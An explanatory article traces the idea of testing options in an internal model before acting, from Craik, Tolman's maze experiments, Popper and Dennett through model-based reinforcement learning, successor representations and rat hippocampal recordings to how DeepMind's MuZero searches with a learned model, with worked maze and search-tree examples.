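# Offline hypothesis testing with internal world models in AI agents

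## Craik, Tolman, Popper and Dennett on trying things out in the head

An agent tests a hypothesis offline when it predicts what possible actions or answers would lead to and rejects the bad ones before acting. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a rat in a maze, a chess program or a language model that operates a web browser. Its world model is the part that predicts what follows from an action. Examples of offline testing in AI include game programs that search several moves ahead, robot controllers that train on experience generated by a world model, and language models that draft an answer, find the mistake in it and start again.

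A chess program can arrive at the same strong move in two ways. One is an internal test, in which the program plays out candidate moves on an internal board and keeps or discards each one because of what it predicts the move would lead to. For example, it might discard a move that it predicts would lose the queen. The other is a learned reflex, in which the program goes straight from the position to the move because training has shaped it to answer that kind of position with that kind of move, without making predictions about the alternatives.

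The psychologists Kenneth Craik and Edward Tolman worked out versions of the idea of trying things out in the head in the 1940s, before AI programs used it. The philosophers Karl Popper and Daniel Dennett later gave it the names that AI researchers still use.

### Craik's small-scale models

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) describes how engineers work out whether a bridge will stand before building it, instead of putting one up haphazardly and waiting to see whether it collapses. He divides this process into three steps. The engineer first translates the outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, then derives further symbols from them by reasoning or calculation. In the third step, which Craik calls retranslation, the engineer builds to the design, or at least recognises the predicted event when it happens. The result is much like that of a full-scale trial, but the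 engineer reaches it using symbols instead of a physical bridge.

Craik thought that machines already did this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of various frequencies into a single one that closely matched the rise and fall of the water at a given place. The machine looks nothing like a tide, so Craik defined a model by how it works. He counted as a model any physical or chemical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. He added that every model is bound to break down somewhere, because it differs from the process in other respects.

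Craik thought models were useful because they are cheaper, quicker and more convenient to work with than the things they represent. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary*, for example, tested a model in a tank. Logically, either boat could count as a model of the other, but designers experiment on the small one for these practical reasons. Craik regarded the nervous system as a modelling device for the same reason, since it lets a person try alternative bridges without building each one and sending a train over it. The brain can also represent far more combinations than anyone could build, because it only has to produce patterns of excitation, which do not need to hold together as physical objects.

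In his most quoted passage, Craik links prediction to safety. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, conclude which is best and react to situations before they arise. The organism's own actions matter here because prediction becomes an internal test only when the agent feeds its options into the model and uses the results to choose between them. A tide predictor, for example, makes predictions but does not use them to choose an action.

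Craik offered all of this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. He argued for it mostly on the grounds that such a mechanism would be useful and that machines of this kind existed. The experimental evidence comes from Tolman.

### Tolman's rats

In a 1947 lecture, published the next year as "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", Tolman argued against the stimulus-response theorists, who held that learning strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. Dolan and Dayan (2013) recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that these theorists' favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman thought that a rat acquires "something like a field map of the environment" and uses it to find its way.

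The two views differ over what a rat learns when nothing rewards it. Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third day and the last from the seventh. Until they found food, the rats kept making wrong turns and seemed to learn little, but just afterward their errors fell steeply. Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment with a 14-unit maze and larger groups. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found it from day 11 and then showed the same sudden drop in errors. Tolman concluded that the unrewarded rats had been learning the layout all along but had lacked a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

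Stimulus-response theorists replied that exploring satisfies a "curiosity drive", so the empty maze did contain a reward. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett dismisses this reply as vacuous because it makes every environment rewarding merely for having something in it to learn. He does grant that something like curiosity must drive any powerful learner.

An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt is harder to explain away. They let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The only reward was a return to a cage with other rats, whichever arm they took. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first run afterwards, the hungry rats went left more often, and the thirsty ones went right more often. A trained preference for one turn cannot explain this, since training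 had rewarded both turns equally. The rats must have remembered something about which arm held what. The result is more convincing because Spence belonged to the rival stimulus-response tradition, in which he was perhaps the most prominent animal-learning psychologist, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*.

These experiments are good evidence that a rat stores knowledge of a maze and can put it to a new use, but weaker evidence that the rat runs through its options at the moment of choice. For evidence of that, Tolman pointed out that a rat will often stop at a fork and look back and forth before choosing. He called this vicarious trial and error, a term he took from the psychologist Karl Muenzinger. Dolan and Dayan report that rats that do more of it learn better, and the behaviour fades as the maze becomes familiar. It tends to appear when a choice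 is hard, for example when the payoffs have just changed. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* notes that researchers have also described it in other primates and in people.

Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, make the interpretation more plausible. Each of its place cells normally fires when the animal is at a particular spot. While a rat hesitates, these cells can fire in a sequence that sweeps ahead along an arm of the maze the rat has not yet entered. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, describe these sweeps as arising early in learning and vanishing soon afterwards, when choice becomes habitual. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal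 lesions chose less accurately in a task where the reward kept moving.

*A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* points out that the hesitation may be related to deliberation without being the same thing. A sweep of activity down the left arm counts as a test only if it affects which way the rat turns.

### What Tolman meant by a map

Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman's map was a device for explaining behaviour, sometimes a literal diagram on paper. In Delmore's view, Tolman used it to argue with other behaviourists about whether psychology should reduce to physiology. Delmore rejects the usual account, in which Tolman put a map inside the rat's head in 1948 and so broke with behaviourism, the school that took observable behaviour as the subject matter of psychology. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in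 the remaining 12 years of his career, and in 1959 he was still describing his concepts as "merely an aid to thinking".

Delmore also revisits the sunburst maze, the most popular of these experiments in textbooks. Rats first learned a single route with several turns to a food box. Tolman and his colleagues then gave them a round arena with many straight paths radiating from it, and some of the rats took the path that pointed to where the food had been. The standard inference is that these rats had worked out the direction from a stored layout, but a lamp shone mainly on the goal location in both phases, so they could have headed for the light. Several well-known retellings leave out the lamp. Textbooks also omit the follow-up studies, according to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review of the sunburst research, and a few researchers have proposed abandoning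 the concept of a cognitive map altogether.

Matsui and Yanagawa (2026), in *Ambivalent Tolman*, build on Delmore's account but find Tolman's position less settled. They stress that late in life he accepted that psychological theory needs "hypothetical constructs", terms whose meaning goes beyond the observed relation between stimulus and response. Accepting them was at least a step towards treating inner states as real. Tolman's writing seems vague enough to support both readings.

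Delmore claims that none of the experiments in the 1948 paper requires a map-like representation, but works through only the sunburst maze in detail. A lamp could explain the result there, but it does not explain why thirsty rats turned right in Spence and Lippitt's Y-maze. The sunburst result should therefore carry little weight, and the latent-learning results can stand without it, whatever Tolman meant by a map.

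### Theories that die in our place

Popper came to the idea through evolution. On 8 November 1977 he gave the first of the Darwin Lectures at Darwin College, Cambridge, which Marciszewski, in *Karl Popper o ewolucji i cudzie emergencji*, counts among the significant events of twentieth-century philosophy. Darwin had become important to Popper's work rather late. *Popper and Darwinism* (2010) relates that he was nearly seventy when he adopted Donald Campbell's term "evolutionary epistemology" for his own theory of how knowledge grows. In the lecture Popper observed that an uncritical animal may perish together with the mistaken hypothesis it lives by. People can put a hypothesis into words, consider it as something separate from themselves and criticise it, so their theories can die in their place.

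In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) turned the remark into a claim about animals in general. He describes a "Tower of Generate-and-Test", a deliberately simplified ladder of designs for brains. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, and natural selection does all the testing by killing off those with bad ones. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat those that bring reward. This works well, in Dennett's words, "so long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". Popperian creatures screen their options internally and discard the truly stupid ones before risking anything in the world. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools from their culture, above all words, in this internal screening.

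A Popperian creature needs some basis for choosing among its options before it acts. Choosing by coin toss would be no better than blind trial and error. Dennett argues that the creature needs an inner environment that favours, more often than not, the actions the real world would also favour. This inner environment must contain a lot of accurate information about the outside world, but it need not be a perfect replica. Dennett remarks that a perfect replica would include a little stove in your head hot enough to burn the little finger you put on it.

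In *Kinds of Minds* Dennett illustrates this with flight simulators, which let pilots find out what works in a crisis without risking their lives. The example is slightly misleading because simulators copy the world so literally. Dennett thinks it would be "equally Popperian" to have pilots read a book about everything that might happen in the cockpit, though probably less effective. He requires accurate information in a form that can stop a bad action before it happens. He counts latent learning in rats as a benefit of this kind, along with bodily reactions such as the fear that holds a crawling baby back from a sheet of glass over a drop, even if the baby has never fallen.

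By this generous standard, Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates as Popperian creatures. Craik required more, a model that works like the thing it models, whereas a baby may fear edges without predicting a fall. How much a Popperian creature must be able to do is still in dispute. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls all four types "cartoons or caricatures" of real minds. His caricature of the Popperian creature is a person who wisely builds and tests "off-line models before acting", and he says explicitly that no real animal approaches its problems with that much understanding.

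### The same idea in a small maze

AI researchers discuss internal trial in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward how to act. In Dolan and Dayan's description, the agent is in some state, such as a place in a maze, and has actions available there. An action leads to a new state, sometimes by chance, and brings a reward, a number that may be negative. The agent has to find a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

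Take a maze with a start and two forks. The table gives everything there is to know about it.

| Place | Action | Leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | west fork | 0 |
| Start | right | east fork | 0 |
| West fork | left | dead end | 0 |
| West fork | right | box of cheese | 10 |
| East fork | left | box of crumbs | 4 |
| East fork | right | dead end | 0 |

The value of a place is the total future reward an agent expects from there, with later rewards usually counted for less. If the future rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the value is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent chooses well, the west fork is worth 10, because the cheese is one step away. The start is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

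Suppose an agent has learned the whole table. The table is its world model, and an agent whose design includes such a model is model-based. At the start, it can run the model forward to predict that going left and then right gives nothing and then 10. A sequence of imagined steps like this is a rollout. The maze allows four of them, worth 0 (left, left), 9 (left, right), 3.6 (right, left) and 0 (right, right). The agent chooses the route worth 9, which leads to the cheese. Running rollouts or a search to choose the next action is decision-time planning, the plainest case of an internal test. With two choices at every fork, there are over a million routes after 20 forks, so a practical planner cannot try them all.

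A model-free agent keeps a score for each action at each place instead of such a table, and it adjusts the scores after real trips. In this maze the scores settle at 9 for left and 3.6 for right at the start, and at 10 for turning right at the west fork. The agent takes the action with the highest score, which is fast and leads to the same cheese as long as the maze stays the same.

Suppose someone then empties the cheese box, carries each agent to it to see that it is empty, and puts the agents back at the start. The model-based agent changes one number in its table from 10 to 0, repeats its rollouts and turns right for the crumbs. The model-free agent still has a score of 9 for turning left. It goes left, turns right at the fork and gets nothing. This corrects its score at the fork but not the one at the start, so it goes left again. The second trip corrects the score at the start, and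 on the third trip the agent goes right. This example assumes a learning rule that completely overwrites the old score at every step. Agents normally use rules that adjust scores more gradually, which would waste more trips.

Dolan and Dayan link model-based control to goal-directed behaviour and model-free control to habit, and they treat the two as ends of a spectrum. One combination is especially common in AI. Suppose an agent has both the table and the scores. After seeing the empty box, it runs rollouts overnight from the corrected table and adjusts its scores as if those imagined trips had been real. By morning, left has a score of 0 and right has a score of 3.6. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this background planning in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent uses rollouts between decisions to improve a policy that it later follows without them. It is model-based and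 has tried out the bad route internally, but it did so hours before the choice. An observer would see it turn right on the first trip, as the decision-time planner does, although it is not looking ahead at that moment.

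## How to tell an internal test from a learned reflex

Whether an animal or a program counts as a Popperian creature depends on how strictly the term is defined. Dennett sometimes sets a low bar, accepting anything that uses information about the surroundings to steer an animal away from some actions before it has tried them. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks that by setting the bar this low Dennett "mishandles his own hierarchy".

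He objects that classical conditioning would be enough to meet the low standard. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. This learning affects how the animal first behaves in a new situation, so its experience does filter its behaviour. But the animal need not consider any action or predict its result. Even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, can learn this way, so it would be a Popperian creature by that standard.

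Godfrey-Smith argues that a Popperian creature has to carry out the whole process of trial and error internally. It needs an internal assessor of consequences to do the testing that the world does for a Skinnerian creature, and it has to generate options in one phase and test them in another. People can do this, and some mammals and birds might, but Godfrey-Smith does not think it is clear that any nonhuman animal does.

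Godfrey-Smith suspects that the testing phase may require causal reasoning. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. A conditioned animal can learn to expect fruit when the wind blows, but an animal that reasons about causes could realise that it can shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box that could be solved with a similar insight. The crows repeated actions that had brought food but missed this solution, which two-year-old children found. This is only indirect evidence about internal tests, since Godfrey-Smith leaves open that an animal might reason about causes without trying out actions in its head, or try out actions in its head without reasoning about causes.

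The best argument for the low bar is that evolution must have got from trial and error to offline models in small steps. Dennett suggests that the simplest Popperian creatures rank their options by the feelings the options arouse, so that some actions have a bad "smell" before the animal tries them. An extreme example is the Garcia effect, in which a rat learns from a single bout of sickness to avoid the smell that went with it. Dennett sees a Popperian rationale in this, but he also calls it "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model", because the rat is easy to trick. He thinks people do much the same when they dismiss a hypothesis because it sounds wrong, before working out what is wrong with it.

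Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, also argues against a sharp line. She thinks it is a mistake to attribute intelligent behaviour to imagination and foresight while treating associative learning as rigid and mechanical. An experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes supports her. Rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime, and later drank lime alone, either sweetened or unsweetened. The rats given unsweetened lime then preferred orange more strongly than the others did, although neither group had tasted orange in the meantime.

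Dennett is probably right that there was no first Popperian creature, meaning one that tests actions internally before trying them. But his standard is too low to distinguish an internal test from a learned reflex. It accepts any filter that uses information about the world to rule out actions, and a learned reflex does that too. A rat can learn to avoid food with a certain smell without predicting what would happen if it ate the food.

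### Four requirements

Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard comes down to four requirements for an internal test:

1. The agent forms candidate actions or answers.
2. It predicts what they would lead to.
3. The predictions decide which candidates survive.
4. What the agent does depends on the result.

An agent can meet some of these conditions without the others. Someone who has already decided to buy a house may imagine living in it and in two alternatives only to feel better about the decision, so the predictions do not affect the choice. A driver may predict a jam on the motorway, settle on the back road and still turn onto the motorway out of habit. Here the prediction ruled out a candidate, but the action did not depend on it.

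*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes robots that meet all four requirements by design. Each robot has a "consequence engine" containing a model of its surroundings, a model of the robot and a copy of its control program. The engine typically generates 30 possible next actions, simulates each one 10 seconds into the future and evaluates the outcomes, which the robot uses to choose what to do. This cycle repeats every half second and covers five minutes of simulated time each time.

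A robot can really test its actions internally and still choose badly. In one experiment, two of these robots had to pass each other. Usually one anticipated a collision and changed direction first, so they passed easily. One time in five, both turned at once into each other's way and briefly dodged back and forth before getting past.

Anyone can check whether these robots meet the requirements by reading their programs, but researchers have to infer whether an animal or a trained neural network does. One way is to change the environment and see whether the agent adjusts its behaviour before experiencing the consequences.

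### Two changes to a small maze

In a simple maze, going left leads through X to A, which has a reward of 10, and going right leads through Y to B, which has a reward of 5. X and Y each have one exit. For simplicity, later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Three agents learn the maze thoroughly, and all go left.

The first agent has cached values, the stored scores of a model-free agent. At the start, its scores are 10 for left and 5 for right. The third has a world model and runs rollouts at the moment of choice. The second is in between. It has a successor representation, a store of expectations about which places will follow. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits the idea to Peter Dayan and defines each entry as

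M(s, s′) = E[I(s₀ = s′) + γ I(s₁ = s′) + γ² I(s₂ = s′) + …]

Here the agent starts at s and follows its current policy. I is 1 if the agent is at s′ on that step and 0 if it is not, and E takes the average over what might happen. M(s, s′) is therefore the number of visits to s′ that the agent expects, with later visits counted for less if γ is below 1. To get the value of s, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each place by the reward there and adds up the results:

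V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

In this maze, the agent keeps separate expectations for going left and going right. If it goes left, it expects to visit X once and A once, so the value of going left is 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. The value of going right is 5. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out that an agent can learn these expectations by model-free methods and still recalculate its values quickly when a reward changes.

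Suppose the reward at A drops to 0, and each agent learns this by being placed at A, without making the trip from the start. The agent with cached values still goes left and gets nothing, like the model-free agent in the cheese maze. The agent with the successor representation still expects left to lead to A, but it now multiplies that expected visit by a reward of 0, so it goes right. The agent with rollouts also goes right.

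The next test restores the reward of 10 and swaps the destinations, so that X leads to B and Y leads to A. The agents learn this by starting at X and at Y. Going right from the start is now the best choice, and the agent with rollouts finds it by combining what it knows about the first step, that right leads to Y, with the new fact that Y leads to A. The agent with the successor representation fails this time. It has corrected its predictions for trips that begin at X or Y, but its stored prediction for going left from the start still includes a visit to A. It goes left and gets 5, as does the agent with cached values.

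The table gives each agent's choice, with the reward it gets in brackets. It includes two further agents.

| What the agent uses | After A's reward drops to 0 | After X and Y swap destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | left (0) | left (5) |
| Successor representation | right (5) | left (5) |
| Rollouts at the choice | right (5) | right (10) |
| One step of prediction, then cached values | left (0) | right (10) |
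| Cached values, with replay before the choice | right (5) | right (10) |

The agent that predicts a single step predicts that left leads to X and right leads to Y, then looks up its scores for those two places. After the swap, these scores are correct because the agent has just relearned them at X and Y, so it passes the test that the successor representation fails. After the change at A, the scores are out of date, and the agent fails where the successor representation passes.

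The last agent also chooses from cached values, but it has a world model and uses background planning, replaying imagined trips to correct those values before it returns to the start. It can therefore make the same choices as the agent with rollouts in both tests. Something like this replay may happen in rats. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) shows a recording from a rat sitting at a feeder. In 220 milliseconds, its hippocampal cells represented a path through the whole maze that would have taken the rat 10 to 12 seconds to run.

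Passing both tests therefore shows that an agent used what it knew about the maze at some point after the change, but not that it looked ahead when it made its choice. If the agent succeeds only after a rest, replay is a more likely explanation than looking ahead.

The successor representation is a borderline case under the four requirements. The agent compares left and right by where it expects them to lead and acts on the result, so this arguably counts as an internal test. However, it looks up its predictions instead of working them out, and they can be out of date. Cached values do not qualify, because although a score of 10 is a kind of prediction, the agent cannot use it to work out that an empty box at A makes left a bad choice.

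### Tests on rats and people

The standard animal version of the first change is outcome devaluation. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* describes the procedure for rats that have learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The researchers give a rat unlimited access to one of these foods for an hour so that it no longer wants more. They then let the rat press both levers for 10 minutes, but neither lever delivers anything. Withholding the food is essential, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that one lever now brings something it does not want. On another day, they repeat the test with the other food.

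The researchers summarise the result as an index, (V − D)/(V + D), where V is the number of presses on the lever for the food that is still valuable and D is the number on the other lever. A rat that presses the first lever 30 times and the second 10 times scores 0.5, and a rat that ignores the devaluation scores about 0.

Rats often pass the devaluation test. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, all three groups of rats pressed less for the devalued food, regardless of drug treatment. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports the same result for mice that had limited training and had filled up on one of two flavours of a liquid food. But *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes Adams's finding, replicated many times since, that moderately trained animals respond to devaluation while overtrained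 ones keep pressing. An action that an animal first performs for its outcome can therefore become a reflex with more training.

A rat's sensitivity to devaluation is good evidence that it does not rely on cached values alone, but it cannot show that the rat runs rollouts. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* sets out what each account predicts. Under model-free control, the animal should change its behaviour only after experiencing the devalued outcome. Goal-directed control predicts an immediate change, but so does a successor representation if the sequence of actions is well practised. The same problem affects Tolman's latent-learning experiments, whose results *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models without rollouts.

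To tell these accounts apart, researchers also need to change what leads to what. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how Ida Momennejad and colleagues did this with people. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw shortened sequences that began with the second stimulus. In one condition, the researchers had swapped the rewards. In the other, they had swapped the third stimuli, which kept their old rewards. Finally, participants said which of the two original starting stimuli they preferred, without having seen either since the change.

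People adjusted in both conditions, but better when the rewards had changed than when the sequence had. If they had used only cached values, their preferences would have stayed the same, and if they had used only rollouts, they should have adjusted equally well to both changes. The difference is consistent with people relying partly on a successor representation. But a successor representation alone cannot explain why they adjusted to the new sequences at all. They may have run rollouts when they chose, or replayed the new sequences beforehand, and their preferences alone do not show which. Participants had also relearned everything from the second stimulus onwards, so they could have passed in both conditions by predicting a single step and then using an updated score.

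### Recordings from rats at a fork

Brain recordings can show whether an animal represents its options while it is choosing. Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from rats in two mazes. One maze had four T-shaped forks in a row, with food on only one side of the final fork. The correct sequence of turns changed from one day to the next, so the rats had to learn a new route each day. A rat that guessed at every fork would complete one lap in 16 without an error. The other maze had a single fork, and a low or high tone on the way there signaled whether the food would be on the left or the right.

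The researchers implanted electrodes in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, and worked out where each place cell normally fired. They could decode which place the rat's brain was representing at each moment from the cells' combined firing. This was usually roughly where the rat was. A mismatch could have been noise, so Johnson also developed ways to check whether the cells were jointly representing some other place.

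At the forks, the position decoded from the rat's neural activity swept ahead of the rat, down the paths it could take. These sweeps accompanied vicarious trial and error and depended on the task and the rat's experience. The blog post *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* (2008) discusses an example from the published paper in which the sweep is clearest between about 120 and 280 milliseconds, while the rat pauses.

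Johnson also asks whether a sweep has to reach the goal to be useful for planning. In principle it does not, because the rat could stop partway and use a stored value for that place, as the agent that predicts a single step does in the small maze.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that the switching was more regular in rats running towards a fork. Hippocampal cells alternated between the two upcoming paths at 8 Hz, spending about an eighth of a second on each. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the switching became stronger as the rats neared the fork, but it did not seem to directly control which path they took.

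These recordings are the best evidence here that an animal forms candidates at the moment of choice. A sweep of hippocampal activity down the left path also looks like a prediction of where left would lead, although it does not show that the rat predicts what it would find there. The evidence is weaker for the other two requirements, that the predictions rule out an option and that the rat's turn depends on this. Another part of the brain might compare the paths that the hippocampus represents, or the sweeps might accompany a decision that the rat makes another way.

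Damage to the hippocampus makes rats choose less accurately in some tasks, but it disrupts both the sweeps and the rats' memory of the maze. A better experiment would be to change what a single sweep represents and check whether the rat then turns the other way. This is easier to do in an artificial network. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a prediction from the network's internal activity, then alter that activity and see whether the chosen action changes.

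## How MuZero searches with a learned model

MuZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays board games and video games without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it combines a hand-designed search with a world model learned from play. As with Winfield and Blackmore's robots, anyone can read in the code how MuZero tries out moves, but its world model is a neural network, which is much harder to understand.

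### From the board to a search tree

MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a latent state, s⁰, a compressed internal description of the situation. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In chess, they are the last 100, because MuZero needs a longer history to predict draws correctly. In Atari video games, they are the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them.

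The dynamics function, g, takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state:

r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹)

The prediction function, f, takes any latent state and gives two things:

p, v = f(s)

Here p is the policy prior, which gives each move a probability as an initial guess at which moves are worth trying, and v is the value, which in a board game estimates who will win. DeepMind trained all three parts together to predict rewards, values and good moves. The training does not require a latent state to look like a board.

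MuZero can look three moves ahead by applying g three times, but it cannot do this for every sequence of moves. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which sequences to look at. The search builds a tree that starts from the current position and grows by one latent state per simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides each simulation into four stages:

1. Select: starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score at each step until reaching one that the tree does not yet contain.
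2. Expand: use g to predict the reward and latent state that this move leads to, and add them to the tree.
3. Evaluate: use f to get a prior and a value for the new latent state.
4. Back up: go back along the path and update the average value, Q, and the visit count, N, of every move on it.

If a simulation predicts rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ and ends in a latent state with value v, its estimate for the first move is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v, where v estimates the rewards after the third move. In board games the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, so the estimate is v. If a move's Q is 0.6, averaged over three visits, and a fourth simulation returns 0.8, Q rises to (3 × 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.65.

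The "Monte Carlo" in the name refers to chance. *Minibal* (2026) summarises the original method, which evaluated a new position by playing randomised games from it. MuZero uses its learned value instead, so each simulation needs only one call to g and one to f. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

### How the search overturns a first impression

The score in the selection stage has two parts. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write it in this form:

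score = Q + c P √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

P is the move's prior and ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the other term favours moves with a high prior and few visits. The factor c, which sets the balance between them, starts at 1.25 and rises only to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, so the example below keeps it at 1.25.

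Suppose MuZero has two moves. Move A looks better at first, with a prior of 0.8 against 0.2 for B. But every simulation that starts with A returns a value of 0.3, and every simulation that starts with B returns 0.7. An unvisited move has a Q of 0. Both moves' scores are 0 at the start, so we assume the first simulation tries A, which has the higher prior.

On the second simulation, A scores 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.8 and B scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.25, so the search tries A again. The table shows how the scores change.

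| Simulation | Earlier visits to A | Earlier visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | A |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.61 | A |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.66 | B |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.05 | B |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.82 | B |

Each visit to A shrinks the bonus A gets from its prior and increases B's bonus. On simulation 8 the search tries B for the first time and gets a value of 0.7. It then keeps choosing B, which overtakes A on simulation 15 with eight visits to seven. After 50 simulations B has 35 visits and A has 15.

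MuZero picks each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the move's visit count and T is a setting called the temperature. After 50 simulations, it would play B 70% of the time with T at 1, and 97% of the time with T at 0.25, the setting for the last part of Atari training.

The values change during a real search. If the opponent had a strong reply to B, later simulations would probably reach it, lowering B's average and sending the search back to A.

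### AlphaZero has the rules

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero searches in almost the same way, but with the true rules of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three things AlphaZero gets from the rules during a search: the position a move leads to, which moves are legal there, and whether the game is over. MuZero gets all of this from its network, except that it checks which moves are legal in the current position. Further down the tree, a simulation can include an illegal move or continue after someone has won.

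In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what such a search contains by training MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into pictures of the board. In Gomoku, one of the games they tested, the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one search tree, MuZero placed a stone on an occupied point. In another branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but White's late five in a row did not change the predicted value. The values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so these mistakes did little harm.

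Having the true rules does not guarantee perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, where researchers can check moves against perfect play. It played both games well but could not consistently choose the best moves. The rules give AlphaZero the exact result of each move, but it still relies on a learned estimate of the position's value wherever a simulation stops.

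In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it in Go, despite using less computation per position. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and human testers score 100%. The previous best program, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. But MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human testers averaged 4,753 points.

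MuZero's Atari scores are poor evidence that internal tests are necessary for playing well. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that matched those scores without deep search. It learns a model during training but chooses its actions directly from its policy.

### Later versions and uses

In the example above, a search that stopped after seven simulations would never have tried B. Stopping early can even lead to a worse choice than not searching. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves that have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. An agent that picks moves at random according to the priors gets 0.2 on average, while one that uses two simulations to try the two moves with the highest priors, then plays the better of them, always gets 0.

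Their version, Gumbel MuZero, adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's prior and takes the moves with the highest totals as candidates. In the three-move example, the good move would be one of the two candidates about 49% of the time. The search then eliminates candidates in rounds. With 16 candidates and 200 simulations, it runs 50 simulations across all 16, 50 across the best eight, 50 across the best four and 50 across the last two. If the values are correct, the result is on average at least as good as following the priors. He et al. note that this method plays Go strongly with only two or four simulations.

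Much recent work builds on this search, some of it to improve speed. *TransZero* (2025) expands the tree in parallel instead of adding one latent state at a time, and *OptionZero* (2025) lets the search use learned sequences of actions as well as single actions.

Robots have continuous actions, such as turning a joint by any amount, so the search cannot list every option. An earlier version, Sampled MuZero, draws a small set of candidates, typically from a bell curve over possible actions, and searches among those. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) notes that when the winning candidate is far from the centre of the curve, training on it tends to widen the curve, which makes the robot's actions noisier.

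The paper's solution divides each joint's range into steps. Ten steps for each of 20 joints would give 10²⁰ combinations, so the method samples a few steps per joint and combines them into whole-body candidates. It searches among these in several rounds and always keeps the best candidate so far. The method had the best overall results on two sets of simulated control tasks and produced smoother movements.

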